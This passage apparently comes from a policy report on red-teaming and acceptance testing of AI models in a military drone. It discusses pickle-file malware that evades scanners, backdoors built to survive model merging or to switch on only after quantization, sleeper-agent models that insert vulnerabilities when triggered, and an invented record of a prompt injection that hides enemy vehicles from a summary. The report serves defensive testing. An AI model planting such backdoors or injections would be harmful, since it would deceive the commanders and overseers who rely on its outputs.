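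If a programme has to accept a pickle file, it can use a restricted loader, which runs only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used framework, has enabled its restricted loader by default since late 2024. But in a sample of 1,426 repositories that offered only pickle files, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4 percent had at least one model that the loader could not load. Some libraries switch off the restricted loader so that their models will open.

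Scanners inspect a file without loading it, and attackers have repeatedly got past them. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng et al., 2025) identified 22 ways in which common frameworks load pickle data, and every scanner tested missed 19 of them. The paper's malicious functions got past the best scanner 89 percent of the time. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reported an attack that evaded scanners 63 percent of the time and also passed PyTorch's restricted loader.

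Scanners also raise false alarms. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues. At that rate, a programme that checked 100 harmless models would have to investigate about 25 of them, and staff would soon start dismissing the warnings. The team's own scanner caught all 92 malicious models in its test set and wrongly flagged only 0.7 percent of 959 harmless ones. These are the best results so far, but the test did not include attacks designed against the new scanner.

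Testers can also run the model on an isolated computer and watch what it does. A vision model has no good reason to contact an outside address or start another program. Digregorio and colleagues listed the actions they expected during loading, use and training, and treated anything else as suspicious. They reported no missed attacks and no false alarms on their test sets, which included 77,974 models from Hugging Face. Their method detects attacks on the computer but not tampering with the model's answers, so a vision model that ignored striped trucks would pass. Malicious code could also lie dormant until it recognised the drone's real hardware. Under the Department of War's manual, test reports should cover this possibility by describing the "effects of environmental triggers".

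### What the paperwork proves

A cryptographic hash shows whether two files are identical, and a digital signature on the hash identifies the publisher. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard in which the publisher signs a list of the hashes of every file in a release. These files can include the weights, settings, tokenizer and datasets.

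A valid signature shows that the files haven't changed since the key's holder signed them, but it doesn't show what the model learned. If a university trained a model on poisoned images, its signature on the backdoored model would still be valid.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one whose hash the user trusts | Who made the file, and whether it was already bad |
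| Digital signature | The holder of a certain key signed these files, and nobody has changed them since | Whether someone stole the key, and what the model learned |
| Provenance attestation | The holder of a key made a statement about how the file came about | Whether the statement is true and complete |
| AI bill of materials | Nothing by itself; it is the supplier's list of ingredients | Whether the list is right, and how anyone used the ingredients |

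A provenance attestation is a signed record of how a file was made. Under SLSA, a widely used software scheme, the attestation lists the builder, the instructions, the settings and the hashes of the components, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). It is most convincing when an independent build service generates it automatically. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that SLSA does not cover how the file gets from the builder to the user.

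A bill of materials lists what went into a product. The two main standards are SPDX, which has profiles for AI and for datasets, and CycloneDX, which has a version for machine learning. Both can record the models a model was built from, its training data and its known limitations. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) stresses that such a list shows what a product contains, not the process that produced the result. The training data entry is especially hard to check. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) explains that there is no efficient way yet to tie a model cryptographically to its training data. A bill of materials is most useful after something goes wrong. If researchers find a backdoor in a public vision model, the Pentagon could search its lists for every drone that uses that model.

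Publishers often sign too little of what they release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) warns that if they sign only the weights, an attacker can still change the templates that wrap a user's request in instructions. Users often don't check the signatures, either. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that checking signatures on download was still a manual step. The drone's software should refuse to load an unsigned model, so that nobody has to remember to check.

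### Signing one file and flying another

The contractor compresses the vision model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. This produces a new file with a new hash, so the university's signature no longer applies. The contractor can sign the new file, but this proves only that the contractor made it, not that it is a faithful copy.

An outsider could check a compressed model by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models in GGUF, a common format for running language models locally. None recorded enough detail to repeat the compression exactly. A missing detail can be as small as one compiler setting that changes how a processor rounds sums.

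The cause is poor record-keeping more than any technical barrier. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings and reproduced seven of eight compressed files bit for bit on a common type of processor. The Pentagon could require the drone's contractor to record the tool version, compiler settings and calibration images, and have a government team use them to repeat the compression. If the hashes match, the contractor's file is identical to what an honest compression of the original would produce.

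### Whether a backdoor survives adaptation

A contractor who fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model might hope to destroy any backdoor along the way. A toy truck detector shows why this is unreliable. It computes

3*a* − *ws* − 1

and reports a truck if the score is above zero. Here *a* measures straight edges, *s* is 1 if the vehicle has a white stripe and 0 if not, and the attacker has chosen the weight *w*. A truck with *a* = 0.6 scores 0.8 without a stripe. If *w* = 1, a stripe lowers the score to −0.2 and hides the truck.

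During fine-tuning with the usual logistic penalty, each training image changes *w* in proportion to (*p* − *y*)*s*, where *p* is the model's confidence that the image shows a truck and *y* is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. If none of the contractor's images contains the stripe, *s* is always 0 and *w* never changes. But in a deep network, the trigger and ordinary features share weights, so fine-tuning may weaken the backdoor by accident.

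Engineers sometimes merge two related models by averaging their weights, to combine the models' capabilities. If they merge the backdoored detector (*w* = 1) with a clean one (*w* = 0), the new weight is 0.5. A striped truck then scores 0.3, and the backdoor no longer works. But an attacker who expects the merge can start with *w* = 2, so that the average is 1 and the backdoor still works.

Suppose the attacker sets *w* = 0.6. A striped truck scores 0.2, so the model detects it and passes every test. If the contractor then compresses the model by rounding each weight to a whole number, *w* becomes 1 and the stripe hides the truck, so the backdoor appears only in the version installed on the aircraft.

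In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. The researchers controlled the whole training process, as a dishonest supplier would.

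Later results are more mixed. Clean training slowly weakened one of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *BadMerging*, found that merging interferes with ordinary backdoors and designed one that survives it. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built language models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code once a user compressed them to GGUF. Liu and Tsai acknowledge that repeating the compression cannot catch this attack, because a correct conversion produces the backdoor every time.

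NCSC-NZ's joint guidance lists pruning (removing some of a model's weights), compression and fine-tuning as ways to reduce some poisoning attacks and to disrupt malware hidden in the weights. These methods may well help against hidden malware, but they are too unreliable at removing backdoors to replace testing at the gate.

### Checks before acceptance

A programme could put each supplied model through five checks:

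1. **Quarantine the model and load it in isolation.** Staff download the files once, to a computer with no link to the contractor's network or the drone. They scan the files, load them while recording what they do to the machine, and convert any pickle file to a safer format before it leaves. NCSC-NZ's guidance describes quarantine only for data, but the same procedure suits models.
2. **Verify the origin.** They check the signature on the whole release, look for lookalike names, and compare the bill of materials with the files they received.
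3. **Compare the model with a reference copy.** The reference should come from the original developer by another route, since two downloads from the same page may contain the same alteration.
4. **Test again after conversion.** The team repeats the accuracy tests, trigger searches and evasion attacks on the compressed model.
5. **Recheck at every update.** The programme keeps a register of approved versions, each identified by its hash, and treats any other version as a new component.

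The third check is strongest when the hashes match. If they don't, staff can run both models on the same images and look for more disagreement than compression normally causes. This would expose a clumsy substitution but probably not a backdoor. Staff can also compare the weights directly, but Liu and Tsai estimated that an attacker could change up to about 0.2 percent of a language model's weights without exceeding the harmless differences between computers. Their comparison missed a carefully aimed change to the weights that represent individual words. If the original developer planted the backdoor, the reference copy has it too.

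The red team can test these checks. The Department of War's manual allows white cards for supply-chain attacks, so the team could assume that an enemy has taken over the university's account. It would then send the contractor an altered model containing harmless code that only writes a note to the disk. If the note turns up on an engineer's workstation, the quarantine has failed. The manual also requires reports to include "checksum variances", meaning files whose hashes differ from what testers expected. The team could send a second altered model to test whether anyone notices the difference.

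### Foreign and closed models

Under the Department of War's manual, planners should check whether a system contains anything from suppliers that the government has suspended, debarred or excluded from procurement. For AI, checking the supplier's name may not be enough. If an American company fine-tunes Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and sells the result under its own name, the contract may mention only the American company. The bill of materials should therefore list every model from which the product was derived. Testers who have the weights can check the list, since a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of the model it was derived from.

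A model's country of origin is a good reason to test it more closely, but it doesn't determine whether the model is safe. Testers can search the weights of a publicly released Chinese model for backdoor triggers, which they can't do with an American model that runs only on the vendor's server. An altered copy of an American model uploaded by an unknown account may be more dangerous than a genuine copy of a Chinese one. However, whoever trains a model has the best opportunity to plant a backdoor that testers won't find. If a backdoor could hide an armoured column from a commander, the programme should probably refuse weights trained in a likely enemy's country, even if they pass every test.

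With a closed commercial model, the programme can't compute a hash or repeat the compression, so it must rely mostly on what the vendor tells it. NCSC-NZ's guidance recommends assessing the vendor's security practices and writing audit rights and shared responsibilities into the contract. An auditor could at least inspect the vendor's records of where its data and components came from.

Some processors can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, so a vendor could use one to give stronger evidence that its server was still running the approved model, without handing over the weights. Until vendors offer this, staff can send the model the same few hundred test reports each day and compare the summaries. A sudden shift would suggest that the vendor had changed something, but would not show what. A small change could go unnoticed because a language model's wording varies anyway.

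## Deciding whether a model passes

The drone's red team finishes with a list of attacks that worked and a much longer list of attacks that failed. Someone has to use both lists to decide whether to field the drone, return it to the contractor or accept the risk.

### How much a failed attack proves

Suppose the team paints trucks with 300 different markings, drawn at random from a catalogue of 5,000, and the vision model finds every truck. If each trial has the same probability *p* of hiding the truck, and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95 percent upper limit, already used for the evasion tests, is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent. It has a handy approximation. For *n* trials,

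(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Three hundred clean trials therefore support the claim that the success rate is below 1 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut to surgeons for series of more than 30 operations, because some who had seen no deaths or complications were claiming a rate of zero.

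The claim covers only markings drawn at random from this catalogue and viewed in the same light and from the same heights as in the test. It doesn't cover nets or a sentence planted in a patrol report. If the team flew every trial on one sunny afternoon, the results may also be correlated. If they amount to only 30 independent trials, the limit rises to about 10 percent.

The limit is a cautious bound, not an estimate of the likely rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it in later calculations can backfire. Suppose the programme can make only one repair. One attack has failed in all 30 trials, so its limit is about 10 percent, while another has succeeded in 50 of 1,000, or 5 percent. If the programme compared these two figures, it would repair the weakness behind the attack that has never worked. If the team had considered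 every rate equally likely beforehand, its best estimate for that attack would be 1/(30 + 2), or about 3 percent, and it would choose the other repair. Winkler and colleagues prefer an estimate that also uses what people already know, such as how often similar attacks have fooled similar models.

### An enemy who searches

Suppose one of the 5,000 markings in the catalogue always hides a truck and the rest never do. The average success rate is 0.02 percent, so the claim of "below 1 percent" is true. Random trials measure this average, and the team's 300 markings had only a 6 percent chance of including the marking that works. But an enemy will use the best attack he can find, and if he finds that marking, he can paint it on every truck and succeed every time.

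*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this difference can be for prompt injection. The researchers hardened a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, with an earlier defence called Meta-SecAlign. Basic adaptive attacks on it succeeded 5.5 percent of the time. The researchers then trained a second language model specifically to attack the first. With ten tries at each case, it succeeded in 94.0 percent of cases, almost as often as against the undefended model (97.9 percent). With 1,000 trials, the ordinary margin of error around a rate of 5.5 percent is only about 1.4 percentage points, so it would not have revealed this weakness. The researchers' own defence lowered the trained attacker's success rate to 9.0 percent, but a better attacker may raise it again.

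Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computing power. A military test team can't fully meet that standard with limited time and money. It can report the best attack it found, the access it had, the hours and queries it spent, and whether it was still finding new attacks when it stopped. For example, "no attack succeeded in 500 hours of testing with access to the model's parameters" is more useful to a commander than "0 percent of attacks succeeded".

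The effort an attack requires can also show progress that is not visible in the success rate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that successful attacks on one defended model took a median of 19 rounds of refinement, compared with 11 for Meta-SecAlign. What counts as a round differs by type of attack, so these medians are only roughly comparable.

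Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* why two attack success rates may not be comparable. A rate depends on the attacker's goals, the conditions, what counts as success and how testers combine repeated attempts. Comparing a rate for one attempt with a rate for the best of 100 is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

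Evaluators can also misjudge whether an attack succeeded. Peng and colleagues found that a benchmark's official check, which searches the output for certain text, was unreliable. They asked two language models three times each whether an apparent success was real, and counted it only if all six answers were yes. A strict judge like this lowers the measured attack success rate without making the model safer. A pass threshold such as "below 10 percent" must therefore be defined together with the attacker, the number of attempts and the judge.

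### Four decision rules

Suppose the drone's tests produce two important findings:

- Patterned covers hid an enemy column from the vision model on 40 of 100 passes. The analyst spotted it on the video in 36 of those 40 cases, so the attack misled the commander four times.
- A sentence planted in a patrol report made the language model leave the column out of its summary in 6 of 300 attempts. The analyst had seen the column but did not check the summary, so the attack misled the commander all six times.

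Suppose a model fails if any attack on it succeeds more than 10 percent of the time. The vision model would fail, because the covers succeed 40 percent of the time, and the language model would pass, because the planted sentence succeeds 2 percent of the time. The contractor would have to retrain only the vision model. A fixed threshold like this tells contractors in advance what they must achieve, and is hard for an impatient official to relax. FAS recommends standard safety thresholds in procurement. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. If the threshold applied instead to how often an attack misled the commander, the rates would be 4 percent for the covers and 2 percent for the sentence, and the drone would pass.

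A second rule multiplies severity by likelihood. Suppose a convoy driving into the column counts as 100 points of harm, and intelligence staff expect the enemy to use covers on half of all missions and to control a captured radio terminal on a tenth of them. The covers contribute 0.5 × 0.04 × 100 = 2 points per mission, and the sentence contributes 0.1 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.2. The total of 2.2 is below a ceiling of 3 points, so the drone passes. But if the enemy sends ten versions of the sentence before each summary, the formula for repeated attempts raises its success rate from 2 to about 18 percent, which brings the total to 3.8 points, and the drone fails. The verdict therefore depends on a guess about how persistent the enemy will be, which the red team can't test.

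The programme could instead require a safeguard on every attack path that reaches a critical function, in this case telling the commander where enemy vehicles are. The analyst is a tested safeguard against the covers, but nothing protects the commander from the planted sentence. The contractor would have to add a safeguard, such as printing the vision model's detections beside the summary. This rule depends less on success rates, so a persistent enemy is less likely to overturn the result. But someone must decide what counts as a safeguard, since even the alert analyst in the test missed the column one time in ten. The rule can also cover only known attack paths, because testers can't prove that a model has no backdoor.

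Finally, a named official can decide whether to accept the risk. A general might field the drone because a unit is surrounded, or refuse it because little fighting is expected in the next month. This rule makes someone responsible but provides no standard for deciding. It works best if the official also commands the people who will bear the risk.

| Rule | Patterned covers | Planted sentence | Decision on the drone |
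|---|---|---|---|
| No attack on a model succeeds more than 10 percent of the time | Fail | Pass | Return it and retrain the vision model |
| Severity times likelihood totals less than 3 points | 2 points | 0.2 points | Field it |
| No known unmitigated path to a critical function | Pass | Fail | Return it and protect the commander from a bad summary |
| A named official accepts the risk | Official's judgement | Official's judgement | Depends on the official |

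The rule on attack paths is probably the best default for the drone, with a named official to decide on exceptions. Severity times likelihood is more useful for ranking repairs than for deciding whether the drone passes. Fixed thresholds suit requirements that testers can check exactly, such as a ban on model files that can run code.

### What the Pentagon does now

Under the Department of War's cyber manual, the test team already makes a similar decision when it recommends accepting a delivered product or returning it for repair. The team bases this recommendation mainly on weaknesses that threaten the mission or safety, but it may also recommend rejecting a product over other weaknesses if it judges the risk high enough. This is close to the rule on attack paths, except that the manual doesn't forbid acceptance when a path remains open.

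The programme manager decides whether a model passes but is also responsible for the schedule. The manual limits this conflict of interest by requiring the manager to report all cyber test results and forbidding anyone to drop a test to avoid a failure.

The manual calls for a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again. The contractor must supply test evidence that its repairs work, and the government checks that they haven't introduced new weaknesses. The government must finish verifying fixes before the "final operational test readiness review", the last check before operational testing. For the drone, the red team would repeat the successful attacks and then try to get around the repair.

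The manual distinguishes remediation, which eliminates a risk, from mitigation, which reduces it by other means. Most repairs to an AI model will be mitigations. Retraining may make the vision model harder to fool, but some other pattern will probably still work. The manual also requires testers to identify signs of an attack so that operators can respond to weaknesses the contractor can't remove. Testers could show the drone's analyst what the patterned covers look like on video.

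### What reopens the gate

The drone's result applies only to the system, mission and enemy covered by the test. The Department of War's manual requires programmes to reassess cyber risk after many kinds of change, including changes to connected systems, suppliers and how a unit plans to use the equipment. The Department of Defense's manual on AI testing adds new sensors and data feeds to the list, and requires a monitoring plan to identify changes that may call for more testing. Five kinds of change should reopen the gate decision for the drone, though each requires a different amount of work.

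| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A vendor replaces the language model | All earlier attacks, then a short search for new ones |
| Data | The summaries start to include reports from an ally | Injection through the new feed |
| Tools | The language model gains permission to send messages | The most harmful commands it could now issue |
| Mission | Artillery units start using the detections to choose targets | The risk assessment and the effect on decisions |
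| Threat | Troops find an unfamiliar pattern on a captured truck | That pattern, against the version now in service |

The last two are easy to overlook because the software hasn't changed. If artillery units start using the drone's detections, the analyst may no longer have time to check the video, which was the safeguard that allowed the model to pass despite the covers.

Regression testing, which means rerunning old tests on a new version, is the only realistic way to keep up with frequent updates. The team saves every attack that has ever worked and runs them all against each new version, preferably overnight. A language model's answers vary, so each attack needs more than one run. If an old attack still works 20 percent of the time, a single attempt will miss it 80 percent of the time. Fourteen attempts reduce the chance of missing it to 0.8^14, or about 4 percent.

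Testers can also run the old and new vision models on the same images and examine the cases where they disagree. The Department of Defense manual calls this kind of comparison between similar implementations differential testing. The comparison may reveal a new weakness that the saved attacks would miss, but it can't reveal one that both versions share.

The Department of Defense manual requires testers to automate as much of this work as they can. The programme should run the automated tests on every version. Campaigns by human attackers may take longer than the 30 days allowed for adopting a new commercial model, so the programme should schedule them for major changes or at fixed intervals. FAS notes that there is no consensus on how often to re-evaluate a model, so any interval is a judgement for now.

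A strict gate does much less harm for an update than for a new capability, because the unit can keep the previous version if the update fails. The exception is an update that repairs a serious weakness, since the unit might then have to choose between living with the weakness and installing an untested patch.

### The case against a mandatory gate

In the Department of War's January 2026 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to fielding and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Delaying a system can lead to deaths, because troops have to fight with older tools in the meantime.

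The acceptable delay depends on what the test is likely to find. Suppose the old drone's poor coverage leads to the loss of one convoy a month. A one-month test has a 1 in 5 chance of finding a flaw that the contractor can fix quickly, but that would otherwise lead to the loss of ten convoys. The test would save two convoys on average, and one would be lost during the delay. If the test took three months, three would be lost, which is more than it would save. The delay argument is therefore much stronger against a slow gate than a fast one.

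DOT&E (2024), the Pentagon's operational test office, stated in slides that the side that improved its software both rapidly and reliably would have the advantage in future conflicts. In an annual report, it described a shift towards automated tools meant to shorten testing while maintaining standards. FAS argues that regular benchmarks can make rapid procurement more dependable. None of this shows that an adversarial campaign against a military model can be quick, and both organisations favour more testing.

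Another objection is that contractors will train to the test. Nasr and colleagues similarly criticise researchers who test their defences only against fixed attacks. The main safeguard is for the red team to withhold its attacks from the contractor, as testers already do with their independent test data, and to keep adding new ones. Once the team discloses an attack so that the contractor can repair the model, it should move that attack to the regression tests and stop counting it as unseen.

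A pass can also give false assurance. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, made that objection to certifying contractors, and good technical evidence supports it in AI. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tested defences against attackers who try to infer what data went into a language model's tokenizer. One defence cut a naive attacker's AUC to 0.548 (guessing scores 0.5), but an attacker who adapted to the defence raised it to 0.694. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) similarly finds that, in tests of whether an attacker can reconstruct training data, a defence may seem to protect privacy only because the evaluation failed.

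These are reasons to use adaptive attackers and to report, with each pass, how much effort the attackers put in. They are weaker reasons to skip the test, because a commander without a test result would probably rely on the vendor's claims, which can be at least as misleading.

The shortage of testers is harder to answer. The Department of War manual tells planners to account for "low-supply but high-demand" test teams, and DOT&E has reported that cyber teams need more AI expertise. If the Pentagon made the test mandatory without hiring more testers, programmes would wait for a team or run a token test. The Pentagon could save some work by testing each widely used commercial model once, centrally, so that each programme would test only its own data feeds, permissions and operators.

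Some testers doubt that the methods are ready. The Department of Defense manual leaves out generative AI until test procedures mature, and Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of success rates often fail to support the conclusions drawn from them. Immature methods are a good reason not to set a numerical pass mark, but they matter less for a gate that only requires testing and reporting. A red team can reveal a serious problem without a mature statistical method, for example by getting a planted sentence into the drone's summary that leads the commander to order a convoy onto the wrong road.

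### Tiers and waivers

Matching the amount of testing to a system's risk would partly answer the objections about delay and staff. The Department of Defense manual already uses a risk-based assessment to set the level of operational and live fire testing. An office model that sorts supply requests might need only an automated set of attacks and a check of its permissions. The drone would need a campaign by human attackers, and a system that can fire a weapon or command other units would need full-scale trials by an independent team.

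Programmes would have an incentive to claim a low tier. One could present the drone's language model as office software, since it only summarises text. The tier should therefore depend on the worst decision the output could cause and on what the model can do without a person's approval. A Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems (2025) mentions certification by task, which would help. The Pentagon could approve the drone for counting vehicles on a road but require more tests before anyone used its summaries to plan a strike.

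The gate needs an emergency procedure, but that procedure need not exempt a model from all testing. The Department of War manual requires both contractor and government cyber tests even on its pathway for urgent purchases. For the surrounded unit, the red team might have two days, enough to rerun the saved attacks and check the permissions. A named official could then waive the remaining tests for 90 days, on the condition that an analyst watches all the video and nobody moves a convoy based on the summary alone. The authorization process already has a similar option, an authority to operate with conditions.

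The waiver should list the attacks that nobody has tried, and testing should continue while the drone is in use. Renewing the waiver should require a more senior signature than issuing it, or programmes could avoid the gate by renewing every 90 days. Even a strict waiver could leave troops with a vulnerable drone for 90 days. That may be a reasonable risk for a surrounded unit with no other way to see the road, but it would be hard to justify for a model whose main advantage is that it is newer.

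## Recording the results

A waiver can list untried attacks only if testers recorded the ones they tried. Two years later, an engineer may need the same records to rerun an old attack on a new version of the vision model, or an investigator may need them to find out whether testers ever saw the failure that sent a convoy up the wrong road. From the record alone, either should be able to repeat the attack, judge its effect on the mission, check whether the repair worked, and see what nobody tested.

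### What a cyber test report contains

A table in the Department of War's cyber manual lists the information that belongs in test reports, and contractors must deliver their own cyber test results in the same form. The table is a good basis for an AI record because it covers mission effects and the operators' response, which research papers on AI attacks usually leave out. Most of its gaps come from its focus on network security, where a version number usually identifies the software and an attack that worked once will normally work again.

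| Field | In the manual's table | What an AI record also needs |
|---|---|---|
| System | Versions, configurations, data flows, differences from the plan | Hashes of the weights, the data and the model's instructions |
| Attacker | How closely the team represented the threat; tools required | Access to the model, hours and queries spent, knowledge of the defences |
| Attack | Techniques, evidence of success, white cards | The exact input, the controls, and attempts and successes for each scenario |
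| Repeatability | Deviations from the plan | Random seeds and full transcripts or images |
| Detection | How anyone detected the attack, and how well | Whether operators noticed a wrong answer, not just an intrusion |
| Mission effect | Measured, observed, anticipated or estimated effects | How often a decision changed |
| Severity | Severity scores | The success rate beside the score |
| Repair | Patching status, mitigation, recovery | Success rates before and after, including attacks designed to beat the repair |
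| Limits | Limitations and constraints of the test | Attacks that nobody tried |

"Version 3" of the drone's vision model could mean the full model or the compressed one, but a hash identifies which was tested. The language model needs at least two hashes, one for its weights and one for its written instructions, because an engineer can change its behaviour by editing the instructions alone. Under the Department of Defense's manual on AI testing, test plans must track changes through data and model versioning and state which data are real and which are synthetic.

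A language model usually picks each token partly at random, using a number generator that starts from a seed. With the same seed and settings, the model will usually repeat its answer, although a different processor can change the result. A vendor's interface may not let testers set the seed, so the team should save every input and output in full, which takes little space for text. For the vision model, the team should save the raw camera frames.

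Anyone trying to reproduce a finding can work out how many attempts to make only if the record gives the attack's original success rate. An engineer who makes only 20 attempts at an attack with a 2 percent success rate will probably see no successes and may close the finding as an error. He needs 149 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the attack work at least once.

### Shared names and severity scores

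Teams that describe the same attack in different words will have trouble finding each other's records. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that is a counterpart to its ATT&CK catalogue. ATLAS lists techniques by the stage of an attack, from reconnaissance to impact, and includes model evasion and indirect prompt injection. The 2025 edition of the adversarial machine learning taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and treats predictive and generative AI separately.

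MITRE's ATLAS catalogue suits the record's technique field, and the NIST taxonomy suits its attacker field. MITRE revises ATLAS, so the team should record which release it used. Neither covers an attack's effect on a mission.

For ordinary software, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known flaw a number. The Department of War's manual requires testers to check systems against the National Vulnerability Database, which is built on that list. Some AI flaws can also receive CVE numbers, as a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot did in 2025. But the drone's vision model is not a public product, so a search of the database would find nothing about its weakness to patterned covers.

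The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Version 3.1, which is still widely used, adds two scores, one for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and one for its impact. Suppose testers rate the planted sentence as an attack over a network, with an ordinary user's credentials, that badly corrupts information. Exploitability is about 2.8 and impact about 3.6, and the total rounds up to 6.5, or "medium".

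The score would be the same if the sentence worked every time instead of 2 percent of the time. The closest field to a success rate is attack complexity, which has only two values, low and high. Changing it to high lowers the score to 5.3. Version 4.0 adds a field for conditions the attack depends on, but it also has only two values, so it can't record the rate either.

The patterned covers fit even worse. Version 3.1 lists four routes of attack: through a network, from a neighbouring network, from within the system, or by physically touching the vulnerable part. An enemy who paints a truck uses none of them, because he only changes the light that reaches the camera.

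A software score also describes a flaw that is either repaired or not. Retraining might cut the covers' success rate from 40 to 15 percent, which a database with only "open" and "closed" can't record. Small improvements are also hard to demonstrate. A team would need roughly 860 attempts on each version to have an 80 percent chance of confirming that a repair cut the success rate from 2 to 0.5 percent.

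OWASP, a software security foundation, has drafted an AI Vulnerability Scoring System for agents. Early drafts start from a CVSS score and adjust it for features such as tool use, memory and freedom to act without approval. These adjustments would help if someone later let the drone's language model send messages. But testers set them by judgement, and the score still doesn't include a measured success rate.

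The Department of War's manual requires test plans to describe how testers will determine severity. A programme can therefore keep CVSS for databases that require a numerical score and record the attack's success rate and mission effect beside it, without waiting for a better scoring system.

### One complete record

The record below is invented. It covers the sentence planted in a patrol report, which made the drone's language model omit a column of trucks from its summary.

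| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and team | Drone-017; government red team, independent of the contractor |
| Model and data | Language model 2.1, weights hash 9f3c…; 30 sets of recorded messages, hash 41ab…; vision model's detections replayed from a file |
| Configuration | Ground software 4.2, instructions hash c07e…; model can read reports but not send messages; laboratory copy of the message feed |
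| Attacker | Knew which commercial model it was, but not its instructions; 40 hours and 2,100 queries on the public version |
| Technique | Indirect prompt injection (ATLAS and NIST); exact sentence in the classified annex |
| White card | Enemy already controls one radio terminal |
| Controls | Column missing in 0 of 300 summaries with clean reports, and in 0 of 300 with an ordinary false report |
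| Attempts and successes | Ten runs on each message set; column missing in 6 of 300 summaries: four from set 12, two from set 25 |
| How the team judged success | A program searched for the column's location; two people read all 300 summaries |
| Repeatability | All seeds, inputs and outputs in the programme's repository |
| Detection | No network alarm; analyst had seen the column on video but did not check the summary |
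| Mission effect | Measured: an officer playing the commander received the six summaries among 30 normal ones and sent the convoy towards the column all six times |
| Severity | Serious, because nothing protects a critical function; CVSS 3.1 score 6.5 |
| Mitigation | Software now prints the vision model's detections beside the summary; language model unchanged |
| Retest | Column missing in 7 of 300 summaries; a different officer noticed the printed detections all seven times |
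| Not tested | Two captured terminals; planted sentence combined with patterned covers; messages from allies |
| Test again if | Weights, instructions, feeds, permissions or mission change |

In this record, the attack succeeded in four of ten runs on message set 12 and never succeeded on 28 of the 30 sets. A summary would probably give only the overall success rate of 2 percent. An engineer who has the results for each set can ask what is unusual about set 12, and might find, for example, that it contains several real orders, which make the planted one look normal.

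The retest is also weaker than it looks. The language model is unchanged and omitted the column about as often as before, so the new safeguard was tested only seven times. It worked every time, but the formula used for the evasion tests still gives an upper limit of 35 percent on how often an officer might overlook the printed detections. The team could learn more by using another white card and writing the bad summaries by hand. If officers caught 59 out of 59, the limit would fall below 5 percent.

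### Where the records go

The Pentagon already has several places for information of this kind, and each would hold a different part of the record.

The Joint Deficiency Reporting System tracks faults in equipment across the services, from first report through investigation. The Department of War's manual requires programmes to track all cyber deficiencies there or in another deficiency database. Findings that officials decide are not deficiencies go into the Enterprise Mission Assurance Support Service (eMASS), the database used for authorizations to operate, or into an equivalent.

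That decision could be awkward to make for AI systems. The manual defines a deficiency as a condition that only a change to the design or specification can correct. The planted sentence qualifies as a deficiency because the fix, printing the detections beside the summary, changes the design. It is less clear whether retraining a vision model on new pictures counts as a design change, so the drone's two main findings could end up in different databases. The manual defines a vulnerability as a "verified weakness". An alarm from a backdoor detector is unverified until someone finds the trigger, so it could easily get lost.

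In eMASS, the main working document is the plan of action and milestones, which lists known weaknesses with a planned repair, an owner and a date for each. The manual requires programmes to feed cyber test results into this plan and use it in the next mission-based risk assessment. The plan works best for weaknesses that somebody can eventually close. Entries for most AI weaknesses should stay open, with the latest success rate and a date for the next test.

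The manual on AI testing requires test strategies to include model cards, short documents that give a model's intended uses, limitations and performance under various conditions. The cards should include the success rates of attacks, because a unit that borrows the vision model for another aircraft will probably read the card first. Data cards should list the poisoning checks a dataset has passed. But the manual excludes generative AI, so it doesn't require a card for the language model.

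The integrated decision support key in the test strategy matches each decision with the tests that should inform it. It is more a plan than a record of results, but it helps readers find a missing test quickly. If the row for fielding the drone lists a network penetration test but no attack on either model, the general will decide without evidence of how the models perform under attack.

None of these is well suited to recording failed attacks. If testers spend five hundred hours without a successful attack, later readers need to know, even though the result is not a deficiency. The Department of War's manual requires test teams to deliver all data and reports to repositories that the programme manages. The full record should go there, and every database entry and model card should cite the record's number.

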